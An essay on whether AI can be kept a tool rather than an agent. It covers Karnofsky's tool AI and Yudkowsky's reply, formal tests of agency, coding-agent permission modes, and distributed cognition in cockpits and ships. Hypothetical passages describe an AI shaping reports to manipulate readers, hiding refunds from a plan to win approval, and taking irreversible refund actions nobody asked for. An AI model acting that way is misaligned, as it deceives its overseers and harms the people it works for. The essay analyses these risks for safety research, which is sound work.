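# Where judgment sits in human–AI teams, and whether AI can be kept a tool

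## What separates a tool from an agent, and why the answer involves the user

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that works out an answer or a plan, reports it, and leaves a person to decide whether to act on it. Agent AI carries out the actions it has chosen. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, have proposed building very capable systems only as tools, so that a person always decides whether to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) warns against systems that plan, act and pursue goals on their own, and proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" instead. Whether such proposals can work depends partly on whether anyone can say where a tool stops and an agent starts.

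### Karnofsky's definition

The best-known attempt came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. He objected, among other things, that it had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent.

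On his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they hold. A tool then summarises that calculation for its user, including the effects the action would have along the way and the other options that scored well, whereas an agent carries out the action.

A year earlier, in the emails published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he had sketched the tool as a program for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. With the names simplified, it runs like this:

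```
goal = interpret(user_request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = rate(outcome, goal)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score  = score
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

Changing only the last line to `execute(best_action)` turns the tool into an agent. The first line turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. The loop then predicts what each action would lead to, scores the prediction and keeps the best action found so far. The data and the list of actions are both fixed in advance. Karnofsky thought that only `predict` would have to exceed what people and computers could already do. Tallinn replied that `predict` was the part that worried him, and later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems underneath. *Tool AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, where Karnofsky posted his critique,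 says that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute found similar difficulties of specification and safety in tools.

Karnofsky modeled his idea of a tool on Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on factors like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, or ignore the screen. Maps would drive the car only if someone connected the two, which Karnofsky thought neither easy nor tempting. He made the same point about IBM's Watson. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!* it acted as an agent by giving its own answers, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. Because nearly all software seemed able to work as a tool in this way, he thought tools were the natural default for more general AI as well.

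Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle, which in alignment writing is an AI whose goal is to answer questions. He had seen oracles described in two ways. In one, the makers have shut a dangerous AI in a box and hope to extract answers by force. In the other, they have given it a carefully designed utility function (a rule that assigns every outcome a value, which the system tries to maximize) so that it "wishes" to be helpful. In both cases the system has goals, and misleading the person who asks might advance them. A tool, as Karnofsky described it, has no goals of its own. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no reason to expect it to deceive the user.

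That line was less firm than it looks. In 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that he thought of the system he imagined as a form of oracle. Tallinn doubted that anyone could clearly define a class of AI without goals, because a system built to answer correctly might have the implicit goal of making its answers come true.

The contrast with the oracle concerns what happens inside the machine, whereas `report` and `execute` differ in what comes out of it. The two distinctions often appear together. LessWrong, for example, defines tool AI as something its creators build to be used as a tool, rather than an agent with its own actions and goal-seeking. But an outsider can check a program's last line far more easily than its goals, and the problems with the definition start with that line.

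### When nobody reads the report

A driver who follows every direction from a phone without looking at the map takes the same roads, and makes the same wrong turns, as a self-driving car running the same route software. By Karnofsky's definition, the driver is using a tool, while the car is an agent.

Let *A* be the action the program picks, and *u*(*A*) what the user does on receiving the report. With an agent, the action taken is *A*, while with a tool it is *u*(*A*). If the user carries out every report without reading it, then *u*(*A*) = *A* for every *A*, and the tool and the agent give the same result, however good or bad the calculation was. The definition still distinguishes the two programs, but not their outcomes, which were the reason for wanting tools.

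In 2011, Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether it would be trivial to turn the tool into an agent by adding a main loop that kept consulting the predictor in order to maximise some goal. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." In a 2012 LessWrong thread, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, one participant reasoned that any tool becomes an agent if a programmer replaces "display the plan" with "execute the plan" throughout. A user who carries out every plan the tool displays has the same effect as either change to the code.

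Karnofsky's own case for safety already depended on the user. He told Tallinn that his system would be dangerous in greedy or malicious hands, but that he thought it safe with a well-meaning user who let other people check what he or she did. That covers the user's motives, but a well-meaning user may still not read the system's output.

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), a response to Karnofsky, the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described some of what a careful user adds. He imagined a plan to kill named people one after another. An agent could start carrying it out, but a tool's users would grow suspicious after the first deaths and stop. Armstrong also saw that reading a plan might help little. An efficient plan from a very capable system would look more like instructions to fund one laboratory and write to a certain politician than an order to "kill everyone", and the user would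 have to rely on the tool's summary to know where the instructions led. So *u* depends on whether the user can understand the plan as well as on whether they read it.

Even the laziest driver can refuse to follow a route. The driver will probably look up and stop if it leads into a lake, while a self-driving car may not. The value of this difference depends on how often the driver would step in when it mattered. A person's ability to intervene also isn't unique to tools, since many agents have a stop button.

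Whether a program ends in `report` or `execute` is a fact about the program, even when no one is using it. So a commenter on Armstrong's later post *Tools want to become agents* (2014) went too far in suspecting that talk of "tool" versus "agent" is "really talking about the person using it". But how the program ends doesn't tell us how much a person's judgment shaped the result.

*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) describes a long-standing branch of cognitive science that studies thinking as a process that can spread across people and the objects they work with. Researchers in this field therefore choose the unit of analysis, the system whose thinking they want to describe. It can be one person's head, or a whole ship's bridge or airline cockpit.

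The corresponding unit here would be the human–AI team, meaning the people, AI systems and shared records that together produce a result. Coding agents are useful for studying such teams because people use them heavily and each session leaves a written trace of nearly everything either side did.

### How a session with a coding agent runs

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one. It consists of a language model and a layer of software around it that gives the model access to the user's files and command line. In its glossary Anthropic draws the tool–agent line much where Karnofsky did: what makes the product "agentic" is that it can "act, not just advise". (Confusingly, the glossary calls the individual things the model can do, such as editing a file, its "tools".)

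Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the work as a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. Asked to fix some failing tests, the model might run them, read the errors, search for the relevant code, edit it and run the tests again, using each result to choose the next step. The user can interrupt at any moment to stop or redirect the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of some 400,000 sessions, found that in a typical session the user sends about four prompts, each of which sets off around ten actions.

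This already fits poorly with Karnofsky's two-step account. His tool took its data as fixed, and if it needed more, it would tell the user what to collect and why. A coding agent finds out what is wrong by acting, so it alternates between calculating and executing throughout.

How much of this reaches the user depends on a setting. In Manual mode, the agent needs the user's approval, given through a permission prompt, each time it edits a file or runs a shell command. In Auto mode, now the default for terminal sessions, a second AI system replaces most of these prompts by checking the agent's actions and blocking those it classes as risky. In Plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes changes but doesn't edit the source files until the user approves, which makes it very nearly Karnofsky's tool. The user can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut in the middle of a job, which in effect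 changes the last line of Karnofsky's program while the model stays the same.

### A payment service that charges twice

Suppose a developer maintains an online shop's payment service, and customers complain about being charged twice for one order. The developer tells an AI agent, "We're charging some customers twice. Find the cause and stop it." The agent reads the code and logs and finds that when the payment provider is slow to reply, the service treats the charge as failed and sends it again.

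This is delegation, the handing over of a task together with some of the decisions in it. Anthropic sorts such decisions into two kinds. Planning decisions settle what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions settle how to do it, such as which file to change or which command to run. The developer's two sentences leave at least these open:

| Decision | Kind | Ways it could go |
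|---|---|---|
| What counts as fixed | Planning | One simulated slow reply leads to a single charge, or a week of live payments passes without a duplicate |
| How to prevent repeats | Planning | Never resend a charge, or label each order so that the provider ignores a second request |
| Whether to refund past charges | Planning | Refund at once, refund after a person checks each case, or leave it to customer support |
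| Which code to change | Execution | The function that sends charges, or the one that decides when to resend |
| Which tests to run | Execution | Those for payments only, or all of them |
| Whether to accept the result | Planning | Accept once the tests pass, read the changes first, or ask for another attempt |

Refunds are hard to assign to either side. The developer never mentioned them, and if the agent leaves the old charges alone, the matter is settled without either side having visibly decided it. Refunds are also the hardest decision to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic notes that these copies offer no protection when an action affects a remote system such as a database. The decision to accept the result can also fall to the agent. Anthropic advises users to supply a check the agent can run, because otherwise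 the agent alone decides when it has finished. An agent that writes its own test for double charging still largely makes that decision itself.

Suppose the job runs in Plan mode, and the agent proposes to label each order and then refund every pair of equal charges made within the same hour. A developer who reads the plan may notice that some customers bought the same thing twice on purpose, and remove the refunds. If a developer approves the plan unread, the shop gives away money it had properly earned. In Auto mode, the agent might take the same steps with no plan to approve, and the shop would lose the same money unless the automated review blocked the refunds. By Karnofsky's definition, both developers in Plan mode used a tool, but only the one who read the plan benefited from its being a tool.

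People disagree about who or what has agency in such cases. It might belong to the machine, regardless of what the developer does with its plan; to the developer and the machine as one system; or only to the developer, who can answer for the refunds. They also disagree about whether anyone can measure each side's share of the judgment, meaning how much the result depends on what that side concluded. Counting rows in the table would give choosing a file the same weight as choosing to refund money. The hurried developer's approval was formally a human decision but changed nothing, and it is unclear how many real approvals are like it.

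People still disagree about whether the split can last. Tallinn warned in 2011 that groups with competing systems would feel enormous pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human, and Gwern later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools. Karnofsky expected people to wait until they were very confident it was safe before connecting a tool to something that acts.

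## The view that being an agent is a property of the machine

When a developer switches a coding agent from Plan mode to Auto mode, the language model doesn't change. On this view, the switch therefore can't turn a tool into an agent, because whether a system pursues goals depends on how its makers built or trained it, not on how carefully someone uses it.

Two route planners might recommend the same road today. The makers of one wrote it to find the fastest way home. The makers of the other trained it to send as many drivers as possible past a sponsor's petrol stations, and today the fastest road happens to pass one. Watching the drivers won't show which planner is which. Their recommendations will differ when the fastest road no longer passes a station, and predicting that requires knowing each planner's goal. An alert driver can limit the damage, but alertness doesn't change the planner's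 goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar reason for identifying agents. Goal-directed behavior can go badly wrong in conditions that the designers didn't foresee, and a system with goals may seek resources or protect itself because doing so helps with almost any goal.

### Stopping at the calculation

Karnofsky's hopes for tool AI rested on a version of this view. He thought, though not with high confidence, that intelligence considers possible actions and scores them in separate steps before carrying any of them out. If programmers can find those steps in the code, they can leave out the acting. He called it a category error to describe the resulting program as "wanting" anything. He granted that an observer could fit a utility function to the behavior of Google Maps, but the same is true of any set of actions, so the fit is no evidence that the function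 drives the program.

He accepted that some routes to general AI might not have steps that could be separated this way, for instance if engineers copied and enhanced a human mind without understanding it. But he thought most of those routes would also make the Singularity Institute's plan unworkable, because it required people to design the AI's goals deliberately.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He agreed that what mattered was how the machine worked, but argued that a planner and an agent would be far more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. Both would need a model of the world, a way to locate the user in that model, and a way to find good plans, and deleting the instruction to act would remove none of these.

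Yudkowsky first pointed out that Karnofsky's sketch searches for a plan by looping through every possible action, which no practical planner can do. Even a route planner uses shortcuts, such as first exploring roads that seem to lead toward the destination, and the faster shortcuts sometimes return a slightly worse route. Harder problems depend more on shortcuts. Anyone can check a solution to a Rubik's Cube by making the moves, but by Yudkowsky's account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new software. A planner able to outdo them would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Its "calculation" would already involve powerful problem-solving, and its plans would depend on what it could easily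 invent as well as on what the user had asked for.

Nick Bostrom takes this further in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a reading-group discussion on LessWrong, he argues that a strong enough search process more or less is a goal. One participant objected that a person can pause a constraint solver, a program that looks for values meeting a list of conditions, and predict its next steps exactly, even with little idea of where the search will end. That is a fair reply to Bostrom, since the solver is a powerful search with nothing agent-like inside it. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, because he was describing a planner that devises its own methods, while people wrote every step the solver follows.

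Yudkowsky's next point was that users often can't check the plan they receive. If IBM's chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer when no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Gwern, summarizing Bostrom, notes that some problems, such as a Rubik's Cube, are hard to solve but have answers that people can easily check, but a plan to reorganize a hospital can't be tested so easily.

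A designer might respond by making clarity part of the goal, so that the program prefers plans its user will understand. Yudkowsky thought the real trouble would start here, because the program would then be choosing its words by their predicted effect on the reader. In an example he borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the forecast was accurate. Scoring the program on good outcomes instead of accurate forecasts would reward it for saying false things that lead the patient to a good outcome. If it were scored on the patient's happiness, it would be rewarded for talking the patient into taking drugs. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain.

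Unlike the earlier steps, this last one assumes that something in the system selects reports by their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's tool had no such part, because it summarized its calculation in a set way whatever the reader might do next. Much therefore depended on whether anyone could build a useful summary of this kind, which the two men debated in the comments under Yudkowsky's post.

### The exchange about AIXI

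Their example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed, uses them all to predict what would follow each possible action, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It requires far too much computation to run, but its equations are exact, and Karnofsky hoped they would make the argument more exact too.

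In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The program would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects, using fixed procedures that had no utility function. It would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would question the program, adjust it until the policy looked safe and desirable, and then carry out the policy by other means. They would automate more of the process only after many good results. Karnofsky thought this kind of experiment would be safer than trying to work out a complete theory of safe goals before anyone had a working system.

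Yudkowsky replied that the plan failed at its first step. AIXI's reward depends only on its own inputs, and the programs it uses for prediction might represent the world as atoms, as quantum fields or in some way nobody would recognize. The user can't identify which part represents a patient, so they can't ask for the patient to recover and can only ask for inputs of a certain kind. Even in a toy universe such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, nobody knew how to specify an AIXI-like system that would try to make a particular moving pattern rather than make its inputs look as if it had.

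Printing AIXI's policy would also be difficult, because the policy is a list of raw outputs with no explanation, and making it readable means working out which sentences people will understand. A program also can't list all of a plan's effects, because every action has far too many, so it has to choose the ones people care about. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A program without the information that people value music might not mention that effect.

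Both men made concessions. Karnofsky said he had never meant AIXI as a promising design, and that the problems sounded very difficult in Yudkowsky's terms. But he argued that ordinary software had solved similar ones. Nobody could make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, yet its route display shows drivers the predicted result and roughly the reasons for it. He later allowed that general AI might need a substantially different approach from normal software. Yudkowsky said that AIXI's difficulties need not apply to every design. He thought a powerful planner whose reasoning people could read was conceivable, though hard to build, and admitted that he couldn't formally describe the system Karnofsky wanted either. He expected that keeping parts of his own planned AI understandable might account for 30% of the difficulty of building it.

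The remaining disagreement was about how often people can make complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be very hard to find out why it made any one recommendation. Karnofsky's intuition was that its builders had good ways of doing this.

Within a few years, Karnofsky had moved toward Yudkowsky's side. In 2012 he had suspected that so few AI experts worried about the goals of advanced systems because of the tool–agent distinction. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he no longer believed the experts had strong reasons like this for their lack of concern. He gave his technical reasons in a longer personal write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He now thought that reinforcement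 learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning, like deep learning in general, also seemed to make a program's reasoning extremely hard to follow. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk than before that they would prove infeasible.

None of this counts against the idea that agency is a property of the machine. If a network has learned to go straight from what it observes to what it does, there may be no `execute` line to delete, but that is a fact about its construction, just as Karnofsky's two steps were. The argument weakened Karnofsky's confidence that designers would usually have the choice. Yudkowsky thought that anyone deciding to build a planner should understand exactly what people gain by routing its plans through a human, but he conceded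 that he hadn't got far in explaining this.

### From a useful description to a test

Neither man offered a way to tell whether a given system has goals. The usual starting point is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's composition. With the design stance, we use what its makers built it to do. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will act on its beliefs and desires. The physical stance works well for a falling stone, but a chess opponent's moves are usually easier to predict from what the opponent wants.

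Whether it is more useful to treat a machine as an agent can vary with the observer, which is a problem for the view that agency belongs to the machine. A chess engine's programmer may be able to predict a move from the code, while the person playing against it has to think about its aims. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises this problem and favors an account in which the system determines its own goals. On that account, an agent follows its own laws at a coarser level of description than the physics of its parts. The paper acknowledges that science has had no formal definition of agency in this strong sense.

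Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They described a "device" by how it responds to each input, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. They then asked which kind of description better predicts the behavior someone has actually seen. Starting with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives

```
P(agent | behavior) = G / (G + D)
```

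where *G* is the probability of that behavior averaged over the possible goals, and *D* is its probability averaged over the possible devices. If the goals give the observed behavior a probability of 1 in 50 and the devices give it 1 in 450, then the system is an agent with probability 0.9.

Their informal examples show how the calculation weighs simplicity and predictive accuracy. Saying that a stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, so physics describes its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The move-choosing network of the Go program AlphaGo is almost impossible to describe as a device, because that would require listing an enormous number of seemingly arbitrary weights. "It wants to win at Go" is short and predicts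 well, even when the network plays without searching ahead.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method by moving a triangle around a small grid containing walls and four colored balloons. An agent could have any of four goals, one per balloon. A device reacted to its last move and to what lay in front of it, which allows about 10^14 devices. Using the method, they classed some paths as a device's and others as an agent's, and they could still identify an agent that occasionally switched from one balloon to another. But they acknowledge that the result is a subjective probability, and it depends on which goals and devices the observer thought to include.

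Kenton and colleagues found two further problems with this approach. When a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, its behavior is so simple that describing it in terms of goals can't make the description shorter. And because the method uses only a system's actual behavior, it can make an accidental effect look like a goal. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would seem to be trying to stop the water.

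Their alternative is to change the world and see whether the system changes with it. On their definition, a system is an agent if it would follow a different policy were its actions to have different effects. A company that sets its prices to maximize profit will set different ones if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, but the rock stays the same if the pipe is made wider. Let π(*m*) be the policy a system follows once it has had the chance to learn that its actions affect the world in manner *m*. For an agent, π(*m*) differs for at least some values of *m*, whereas for the rock it is always the same.

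Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, those probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change starts going left. It also goes left if the experimenter instead makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

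Two more interventions show what the mouse is adapting for. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. If its choice no longer affects anything, it stops responding to where the cheese is. The second check is needed because many things respond to changes in the world without trying to bring anything about. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

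### A thermostat, a route planner and a coding agent

The thermostat fails the test on its own, because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally fails the test on its own. They admit that including the creation process is inconvenient, but they see it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

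They don't discuss route planners, but by the same test a planner's display isn't a decision aimed at the driver's arrival. When a bridge closes and the planner receives the update, it displays a different route, as if adapting to get the driver home. But it would still change the route if every driver had stopped looking at the screen and it had data showing this, whereas the mouse stopped responding once its choices made no difference. This is close to what Karnofsky meant when he said that Google Maps had no reason to trick him. The planner and the company that maintains it, taken together, might pass the test, because the engineers would probably stop improving a display that nobody used.

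A system that only displays things can still count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues examined a proposed design for a recommender, a program that picks posts or videos to show people. Its designers wanted to remove any incentive to change users' opinions, so they scored it on the clicks predicted by a model of each user instead of on real clicks. But if engineers build the model from past clicks, as they commonly do, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and through it what the recommender learns to show. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a recommender could be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

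The recommender is a tool by the standard of Karnofsky's last line, since it reports and people decide what to click. Yet Yudkowsky's worry applies to it in full. Unlike the route planner, it uses people's reactions to determine what to show them next. That feedback results from how its makers built and trained it, and on this view, those are the facts that determine whether a system is an agent.

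The coding agent is harder to classify. Its language model doesn't learn new weights during a session, so a strict reading treats it like any other frozen policy, a fixed rule for turning everything it has read so far into the next action. But that includes the results of its own actions. Suppose the agent is working on the payment service that charges customers twice, and editing a file no longer has any effect because the server is running an old copy of the code. The agent makes its edit, runs the tests and gets the same failure. A capable agent will then look for the reason, find the old copy and restart the server. Over the whole session, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do.

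That counts as a change of policy if the record of the session is part of the system, because the system then learned something and behaved differently as a result, much as the mouse does after a few trips across the ice. If the record is an input from outside, the policy never changed. The first reading seems better for a product meant to act, observe and try again, but the definition doesn't require it.

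The same kind of experiment could detect an agent that shapes its reports to suit its reader. Suppose the agent, in Plan mode, learns that this developer rejects any plan that mentions refunds and approves all others unread. If the agent then leaves refunds out of its written plan but still includes them in what it does, and if it stops leaving them out once approval no longer affects what happens, then it omitted them to win approval. That would be a finding about the machine, even though the test relies on the developer's habits.

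### Whether agency depends on the frame

The question about the session record is one case of a more general problem. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring a system's agency requires first making some choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They start from a 2009 definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions. An agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behavior to pursue them. *Transforming Agency* (2024), which applies the same definition to language models, gives a bacterium swimming toward sugar as a standard case that satisfies it.

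Abel and colleagues argue that each condition depends on a choice:

| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What is inside the system | A person using a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings |
| Source of action | Which causes to include in the model | A wall "falls over", but a wrecking ball and its operator supplied the force |
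| Goals | What makes a goal meaningful | A thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20° |
| Adaptation | Which changes in behavior count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

The row on goals is the most troubling for anyone hoping to infer a machine's aims from its behavior. By a loose enough standard, a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Reinforcement learning has an exact counterpart, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior. Researchers get around this by adding a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, but that principle comes from them, not from the system.

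Kenton and colleagues had already conceded part of this. In their method, whether something counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the real goal, the method will label one of that goal's causes as the goal.

Whether something is an agent depends on the frame of reference, as speed does, but once the frame is specified, the answer is a matter of fact. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both speeds are facts about the passenger. Similarly, "Is the thermostat an agent?" is an incomplete question. A complete version is "Would this thermostat, without its designers stepping in, change its behavior if the heater began cooling the room instead of warming it?" The answer to that question is no, regardless of who asks it.

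The comparison with speed also shows how Abel and colleagues' argument weakens the view. Physicists have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency and leave open how to choose a frame. They describe their argument as philosophical and don't give a formal proof. Stating the boundary isn't enough to settle whether the system is an agent, since two people who agree that the session record belongs to the coding agent could still disagree about which changes in its behavior count as adapting. Both would need to specify the experiment they have in mind, including what they will change, what the system will learn about the change, and which response they are looking for.

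A modest form of the view is still defensible, and it can treat agency as a matter of degree. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring agency along three dimensions: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. The second is hard to reconcile with the idea that agency belongs to the machine regardless of who uses it, because how independently a coding agent operates depends on the mode its user has chosen.

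For some questions, it is fairly obvious where to draw the agent's boundary. To find out whether a program will mislead its users, we have to leave the users outside the boundary and watch how the program's reports change in response to them. To explain why a company's products keep becoming more manipulative, we should probably include the training process. But neither boundary explains why the shop refunded money it had properly earned after the hurried developer approved a plan without reading it. The same machine may have served a careful developer well the day before, so to explain the refunds we have to include the developer.

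Kenton and colleagues found a boundary of that kind by accident. They applied their method to a human and a robot working toward the same goal, where only the human knows exactly what the goal is and the robot has to infer it from what the human does. The method assigned both the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent. They regarded this as an error, caused by a case that broke one of their assumptions, and hoped that later work would separate the two. Someone who thinks the human and robot really are one system would consider the result correct.

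## The view that the whole team is the thinking system

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins treated a crew and its instruments as a single thinking system. He argued that a group can have cognitive abilities and weaknesses that nobody could predict from knowing its members individually. If he is right, the agent in the payment job might be the team formed by the developer and the machine, rather than either one alone.

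### How a cockpit remembers its landing speeds

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins described a job that every airline crew does before landing. An airliner's wings suit fast flight and can't hold the plane up at landing speed. As the plane slows, the crew extends slats from the front of the wing and flaps from the back, which enlarge the wing and give it more lift. Each setting has a minimum speed that leaves a margin above a stall, a sudden loss of lift that is very dangerous near the ground. The crew can't extend everything early, because fast air puts heavy loads on the flaps and slats. So they have to make each change near a particular speed, which depends on the plane's weight.

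Hutchins's example is a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 with a panel that displays its weight as 121,600 pounds. The pilot who isn't flying takes out a booklet of cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, opens it to the card for 122,000 and leaves it where both pilots can see it. The card lists eight speeds for that weight. Choosing the right card therefore gives the pilots the right speeds, and neither has to calculate them.

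The same pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the flying pilot repeats them. Each pilot then slides four small markers, which pilots call speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dial:

| Marker | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 227 knots | Minimum speed with slats and flaps both retracted |
| 177 knots | Minimum speed with slats out and flaps retracted |
| 152 knots | Minimum speed with slats out and flaps at 15° |
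| 128 knots | Landing speed, with slats out and flaps at 40° |

The crew does this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light. Later, as the needle drops toward a marker, the flying pilot calls for the next setting and the other pilot moves the flap handle to the matching label. On final approach, each pilot compares the markers on both dials with the card and confirms aloud that they agree.

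Once the markers are in place, neither pilot has to remember that the first change comes at 227 knots. They don't even have to read the number, since they can see whether the needle is close to the marker. The markers let the crew get the same result by a different process, because the pilots judge whether two things are close together instead of recalling and comparing numbers. People often called the markers memory aids, but Hutchins thought this was a mistake, since they do nothing for a pilot's memory. He concluded that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. The pilots still have to know what each marker means.

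The open card also preserves the decision about which weight to use. It usually sits a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can check that decision at any time.

Not all of this was designed. An orange marker inside the airspeed dial shows the target speed on final approach, and the pilot who isn't flying has to call out any error of more than five knots. The base of the marker happens to be about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is close enough and the pilot doesn't have to subtract. A Boeing engineer told Hutchins that the specifications for a similar instrument didn't give a width for the base. Hollan and colleagues add that when manufacturers replaced round dials with digital strips, they removed the features pilots had been using without realizing it. The Boeing 737-700 brought back the old dial as a picture on a screen.

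Hutchins had observed more than 100 flights and held a commercial pilot's certificate, but his paper gives a simplified account based on an airline's manual, not on transcripts of real crews. It shows what the job requires a pilot to remember, which may be much less than pilots actually remember. He accepted that pilots might well remember the speeds themselves after reading, hearing and setting them, though he couldn't say for how long.

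### A ship's navigation team

Hutchins had reached this view aboard a US Navy ship. He had gone there to study how individuals think in everyday work, and he didn't see how much of the thinking was spread across the crew until after his first period of observation.

Near land, a team of about five fixed the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors on deck each pointed a telescopic sight at a landmark, read its bearing, or direction, and telephoned it to a recorder, who wrote it in a log. A plotter then drew the two bearings as lines on the chart, and the ship was where the lines crossed. Each person's step was trivial, but together the steps computed the ship's position.

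Hutchins also used the vocabulary of computing for the social side of the work, and he insisted that he meant it literally. *Friends at last?* (Toon, 2014) recounts an incident in which a chief told a sailor to watch the depth gauge and report if the water became shallower than 20 fathoms. Hutchins held that the chief's order had created a "daemon", the computer science term for a program that waits for some condition and then acts. The log served as a memory, and also as a buffer because it let the plotter work at a different pace from the sailors on deck.

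He didn't think that teams always do better than individuals. He simulated groups of simple neural networks to explore how patterns of communication affect a group, and found that more communication isn't always better. This gives reason to doubt that a human–AI team will become more reliable simply because the machine asks its user more questions.

### Where the system ends

If thinking can spread this far, researchers need a rule for where the thinking system ends. According to Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Hutchins puts the boundary where the density of interaction falls steeply, which may or may not be at a person's skin. The boundary also moves as the task changes. While a sailor lines up a landmark, the system includes the hairline and the degree scale in the sight. When the sailor reports the bearing, the telephone is part of the system and the scale no longer is.

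Blomberg compares this to a rule from the philosopher John Haugeland. Parts belong to one component if a great deal passes between them in ways that are hard to specify. Separate components meet at an interface, where only a little passes, in a well-defined form. In Hutchins's own example, this rule appears to make the sailors on deck and the plotter separate systems, because the ship's telephone line carries little more than a landmark's name or a bearing.

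Hollan and colleagues, including Hutchins, later reworded the rule to say that a cognitive process is bounded by the functional relationship among its elements, not by how close together they are. By that standard, the telephone line belongs to the system because the plotter can't fix the position without it.

A third option is to treat the boundary of the thinking system as a matter of degree. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) follows theorists who hold that thinking is more or less distributed depending on how closely a person and an object are integrated.

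### Tracing the double charge

The payment job also moves information from one medium to another, and each medium leaves something out:

| Medium | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | Some customers pay twice, and this should stop | What to do about past charges |
| The payment logs | The time and amount of every charge | Whether the customer meant to buy twice |
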